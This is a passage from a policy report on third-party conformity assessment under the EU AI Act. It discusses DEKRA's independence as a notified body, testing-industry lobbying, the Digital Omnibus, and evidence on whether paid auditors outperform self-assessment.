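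The provider must tell DEKRA about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. DEKRA then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. Replacing the face-matching model could well require a new assessment, while a new layout for the operator's screen may not even need a supplement. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not fix it in time, DEKRA must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

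### When does preparation become consultancy?

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top management and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independent judgement.

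The Act does not define consultancy. ISO/IEC 17065 defines it as taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product. On its page about the Act, DEKRA offers to support customers "through every stage", from training to certification, so it will need to consider carefully which of these services count as consultancy.

General training should not be a problem. EU medical device law expressly allows notified bodies to give training that is not specific to one client. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, but a public course on data governance does not commit DEKRA to a view of any particular system.

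A readiness assessment is riskier, and the risk depends largely on what DEKRA gives the customer. If DEKRA reports that a provider has no test results for older people, it does little more than an assessor would in a formal assessment. If it also chooses the images to add, drafts the missing risk management plan or recommends a matching threshold, it would later have to assess its own advice, which would very probably break the ban.

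Repeated reviews are harder to classify, because the reports could together shape the system's design even if none of them contains advice. A provider could correct its system after each readiness report and come back until DEKRA has no more objections. DEKRA's own tests raise a similar but milder problem. A provider may put the results in its technical documentation, and DEKRA's certifiers would then have to be free to reject them.

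Another company in DEKRA's group could also give the advice. Article 31(5) applies to the assessment body, its management and its staff, and does not mention sister companies. Medical device law is stricter and bars a notified body from having links to an organisation that offers such consultancy. Under the AI Act, using a separate company would still not be enough if the assessors were under pressure to approve a colleague's work. Any subsidiary that carries out part of an assessment must itself meet the requirements of Article 31.

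Before ordering a readiness assessment, a provider that wants DEKRA's certificate should therefore get a written answer on whether DEKRA could still certify the system afterwards. Buying the two services from different companies avoids the problem, but the second company will have to learn the system from the beginning.

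## What does the testing industry want, and how strong is the case against self-assessment?

The testing industry wants independent assessors to have a larger role under the AI Act, and it wants a quicker way for its firms to become assessors. Academics and campaign groups also distrust self-assessment, but the industry would profit from replacing it. The case against letting providers assess themselves is good in principle, but there is much less evidence that assessors paid by the providers would be better at assessing AI.

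### What DEKRA itself has asked for

DEKRA's entry in the German lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2022), which it last updated in August 2026, lists its membership in 20 organisations, including TIC Council, the testing industry's international association, and Bitkom, which represents digital companies. The list does not include the TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies. Many of the industry's most far-reaching demands on AI come from the TÜV-Verband, so they are not automatically DEKRA's.

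DEKRA declared lobbying expenses of between €900,001 and €910,000 for 2025 in Germany's lobby register, along with the equivalent of four full-time lobbying staff. The register covers lobbying of the German parliament and federal government, not of the EU institutions that wrote the Act. The expenses also cover subjects ranging from road safety to defence, so they are a poor guide to how much DEKRA spends on AI policy.

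DEKRA's first declared position on the Act dates from March 2024, when it sent German politicians an eight-page paper. In the matching register entry, *Umsetzung Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für Künstliche Intelligenz (EU AI Act)* (2024), DEKRA welcomed the political agreement on the Act. It asked Germany to involve the TIC industry as an independent third party, including in assessments of high-risk products and in AI training, which DEKRA sells. Germany could not have opened much of the market this way, because Article 43 determines for the whole EU which systems need a notified body. A national law can speed up the designation of those bodies.

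In its *Evaluierung des EU-Vorschlags COM(2025) 836 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), DEKRA asked for clear rules on conformity assessment, documentation, tests of general-purpose AI and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under supervision. It did not want simplification to come at the expense of safety, consumer protection or fundamental rights. Much of this wording also appears in a 2026 submission of the same title that TÜV-Verband had filed four months earlier. TÜV-Verband also asked for workable designation procedures.

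The two organisations also signed a joint letter, which the TÜV-Verband sent to members of parliament and several ministries on 11 March 2026. The signatories wanted to keep the Act's "horizontal" approach, meaning one set of AI rules for all sectors instead of separate AI rules in each product law. They accepted simplification, but wanted it done through guidance on how the Act and the product laws fit together. By contrast, the BDI, the federation of German industry, called in its *digital fitness check* for moving the high-risk requirements for Section A products into the product laws.

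AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, and the AI policy organisation The Future Society also signed the joint letter, so the horizontal approach has support from groups that don't sell certification. Their signatures don't show that they want more compulsory certification, because the letter was about where in the law the rules should be placed.

### What the wider industry wants

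In 2021, the TÜV-Verband objected to a rule in the draft Act that lawmakers later kept. Under the rule, AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law already requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues cite the association's comments among those warning that AI can make a product more dangerous even if its product law never required an outside check.

TIC Council, to which DEKRA does belong, has focused more on methods. In a February 2026 strategy paper, it backed continuous monitoring, remote validation, simulation and automated checks, as long as they do not weaken third-party assurance (TIC Council, 2026). Continuous monitoring would suit AI systems that change after sale. It would also give testing companies regular income instead of a fee every few years.

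In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband looked beyond high-risk systems and called for compulsory tests of the most powerful AI models before release. Authorities or independent testing organisations with a public mandate could carry out these tests. Its president, Dirk Stenkamp, pointed to recent security incidents. According to *TÜV will Pflichtprüfung für KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026), the TÜV thought it was not enough to involve testers only during a model's development.

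TÜV-Verband then published a white paper, *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, written with TÜV AI.Lab, the TÜV companies' joint AI venture. According to *Frontier-KI*, a November summary in the trade magazine *manage it*, evaluators would examine a model during development, before release and in operation. Testing companies would contribute their knowledge of sectors such as energy, transport and industrial plants. The proposal goes further than the Act, which already places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risk.

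Under Annex VII, the provider chooses and pays its assessor, a problem that a public mandate would reduce. But the white paper also calls for building up testing expertise, which suggests that much of it does not exist yet. DEKRA's register entry mentions tests of general-purpose AI only as a subject that needs clear rules, and does not include the TÜV-Verband's demand for compulsory tests before release.

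The TÜV-Verband is also arguing to keep medical devices under the Act. EU lawmakers are revising the medical device regulations, and in a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the association warned against using that reform for a "sector exit". After the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December, the TÜV-Verband said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients, and that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

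An exit alone might hurt the testing companies less than these warnings suggest. Device law already requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, and that requirement would remain unless the reform changed it. A cut in the number of independent checks would hurt the companies more.

### What the industry won and lost in the Digital Omnibus

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep one set of AI rules for all sectors (DEKRA and the TÜV-Verband) | Mostly granted, but machinery left the Act's assessment system |
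| Make designation workable (TÜV-Verband) | Largely granted for product assessors, who can often make one application for both laws |
| Clarify tests of general-purpose AI (DEKRA and TÜV-Verband) | Partly granted: notified bodies will test some high-risk systems built on such models for the Commission, but not the models themselves |
| Do not lower protection (DEKRA and TÜV-Verband) | Mostly refused: the high-risk rules apply later, and fewer components count as safety components |

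The testing industry is probably most disappointed that the Omnibus left providers free to assess their own recruitment, credit and education systems. Testing companies also lose at least sixteen months of compulsory biometric work because of the delay.

They did gain an audit of the manufacturer's quality management system for AI in products. The Commission had already proposed this in 2025, so the industry's letters of February and March 2026 cannot have caused it. The other results that match the industry's requests are also weak evidence of its influence.

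Consumer representatives also objected to the package. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the changes would lower consumer and data protection. It also criticised the Commission for pushing far-reaching changes through an accelerated procedure meant for technical amendments.

### The case against self-assessment

A provider that assesses its own system has usually spent heavily on it and may have customers waiting. It loses sales at once if it fails the system, while the harm from passing a bad one falls mostly on job applicants or borrowers, who did not choose the software and may not know that anyone used it.

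Many critics therefore want an outside check. In a joint opinion in June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities asked for third-party assessment to be the general rule for high-risk AI. The *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin calls for independent audits because relying mainly on internal assessment may weaken democratic oversight, transparency and the protection of fundamental rights.

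The institute also worries that the Act shifts regulatory power to private actors, including through harmonised standards. DEKRA is itself a private actor, so this argument supports independent supervision more clearly than it supports paying a testing company to provide it.

In recital 125 of the Act, lawmakers accepted that third-party assessment matters for high-risk AI, but limited its use for systems outside product safety "at least in an initial phase". Their reasons were that professional certifiers' current experience is in product safety and that these systems carry different kinds of risk. Certifiers have much more practice in testing whether a lift will fall than in judging whether recruitment software treats older applicants fairly.

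That is a good reason for a slow start, but it does not show that providers are more competent or more honest. It could also justify waiting forever, because certifiers will not gain much experience with recruitment software while few providers have to hire them.

Vague requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, make the provider's conflict of interest worse because they let it choose the reading of the law that suits its product. A provider of CV-screening software could, without lying, test for bias by sex but not by age, or report an average that hides poor results for a small group.

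A notified body would have less reason to choose the lenient reading, but it would be working from the same vague text, and its methods are also immature. According to Jürgens (2026), in the Die Zeit article *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, TÜV AI.Lab still has to work out how to recognise a trustworthy AI system.

Some in the industry accept that document checks are not enough. TÜV AUSTRIA's *The EU AI Act is in force* (2024) argues that certificates based only on "paper audits" are unsuitable for high-risk AI, and that an assessment must cover how the system functions and performs. By that standard, a notified body that only read the provider's test reports would often add little.

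Critics also object that regulators see problems late. No authority has to approve a self-assessed system before sale, so the first outside examination may come after a complaint. Complaints may be rare, because rejected applicants cannot tell whether biased software caused the rejection.

Supporters of self-assessment answer that market surveillance is the backstop. Authorities can demand a provider's documentation, order corrections and impose fines, which gives providers a reason to be careful. This works only if authorities have enough staff to check. Germany was evidently still setting up its system in July 2026, seventeen months before the Annex III rules apply. That month, its upper house cleared the country's implementing law, which will concentrate market surveillance at the Federal Network Agency. In TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, Patrick Gilroy, the association's AI policy officer, welcomed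 this but urged the government to give the agency enough staff and technology from the start.

### What happens after the first check

Jacobs and colleagues make the most detailed legal criticism, which concerns the time after sale as much as the first assessment. They argue that a one-time inspection cannot settle whether a continuously learning or opaque system will keep meeting the requirements. A system that learns from the consequences of its own decisions can become more biased over time. The assessor therefore has to return for further checks and examine how the company handles changes and unexpected events.

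Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system once, and no outsider audits it regularly afterwards, as the notified body does under Annex VII. The provider must still monitor its AI system after sale, but it largely supervises that monitoring itself.

Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap in the AI Act's coverage. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from compulsory third-party assessment under device law, even some in the highest risk class. The AI Act uses that assessment requirement to decide whether AI in a medical device is high-risk, so its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to AI in the exempt devices.

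Jacobs and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the Commission's Omnibus proposal, which added the quality management audit but deleted a provision on examining the technical documentation and testing the system. For products assessed only through the manufacturer's quality assurance, an assessor could then have approved the organisation without testing the AI. Jacobs and colleagues want both the audit and the technical examination to be compulsory.

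All four work for DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, although their article says the views are not necessarily those of their employer. DAkkS is a non-profit public authority, but it accredits assessment bodies, so more compulsory third-party assessment would give it more work. Readers can check the legal points against the Act, and the difference between Annexes VI and VII is clear from the text. The claim that outside surveillance would catch more failures is reasonable, but it is inferred from how AI systems behave rather than measured.

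### Cost and capacity

Compulsory certification would burden small companies most. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the German AI Association complained of disproportionate burdens on start-ups and smaller firms and cited the Commission's estimate of up to €5 billion in savings by 2029. That estimate does not separate out the cost of notified bodies, so it cannot show what extending third-party assessment would cost.

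TÜV AUSTRIA replied to such fears that, in its own experience, even audits of complex models took an acceptable amount of time and money for the companies. But its customers had chosen to be audited, so they would not include start-ups that could not afford an audit. Prices are not public, so it is hard to say who is right.

The shortage of assessors is a stronger objection. If every new recruitment and credit-scoring system needed a certificate from December 2027, providers would depend on bodies that may not have been designated yet. The BSI (2026) recommendations on the Omnibus also dealt with the capacity of notified bodies, and TÜV-Verband's *Akkreditierungs-Readiness als Voraussetzung für einen funktionierenden EU-Binnenmarkt* (2026) called for the coming revision of EU product rules to also cover accreditation. More assessors would probably appear if the law guaranteed them customers,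 but hiring and training people takes time. The Commission could limit the problem by using its power under Article 43(6) for one area first, such as recruitment, and requiring only part of the Annex VII procedure.

### Do paid assessors do better?

The testing industry has a commercial interest in compulsory testing. The TÜV-Verband advertised the TÜV companies' own certification programme in the same month that it demanded compulsory tests of AI models. TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* presents the programme alongside a survey finding that 79% of Germans fear incalculable risks from AI. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine the industry's evidence closely.

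Some of that evidence comes from market surveys of household electrical goods. IFIA, a predecessor of TIC Council, reported far more safety-critical faults among products that manufacturers had declared safe themselves than among independently certified ones. This comparison cannot show how much of the difference certification caused, because a careful company that sells expensive products may be more likely both to have them certified and to make them safe. Laboratories also have long-established tests for kettles but not for recruitment software.

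There is better evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Under this ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did.

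The researchers changed the auditors' incentives for 233 randomly selected plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The trial shows that an outside auditor can be nearly useless if the client controls the job. It did not compare outside audits with self-assessment, so it cannot show that Europe should leave AI providers to check themselves. European notified bodies have more to lose than the auditors in Gujarat, because accreditors and public authorities supervise them and can stop them from working in a field. But a lenient judgement that a face-identification system is "appropriately" accurate is much harder to prove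 wrong than a false pollution reading, which a second measurement can easily expose.

The AI Act already contains a small part of the Gujarat remedy. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission appears to choose the notified body, although the provider still pays. Random assignment, or repeat tests by a second laboratory, would address the conflict of interest more directly than more client-paid assessments.

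The case of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows a different weakness. PIP used cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and hundreds of thousands of women received its implants before French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010. The German company TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system as its notified body. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants tested, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. The court ruled that the law did not generally require unannounced visits or product tests unless there was evidence that a device might not comply.

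Self-assessment would not have stopped PIP either, since the manufacturer itself was cheating. The case mainly shows that an assessor who announces visits and relies on what the company presents can miss a determined fraud for years. An AI provider could try something similar by submitting one version of a model and selling another.

Annex VII requires notified bodies to run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, which is a stronger check than TÜV Rheinland was obliged to make. But it doesn't require unannounced audits, which EU medical device law now requires at least once every five years. To catch a swapped model, a notified body would need to test the version customers use, without telling the provider in advance.
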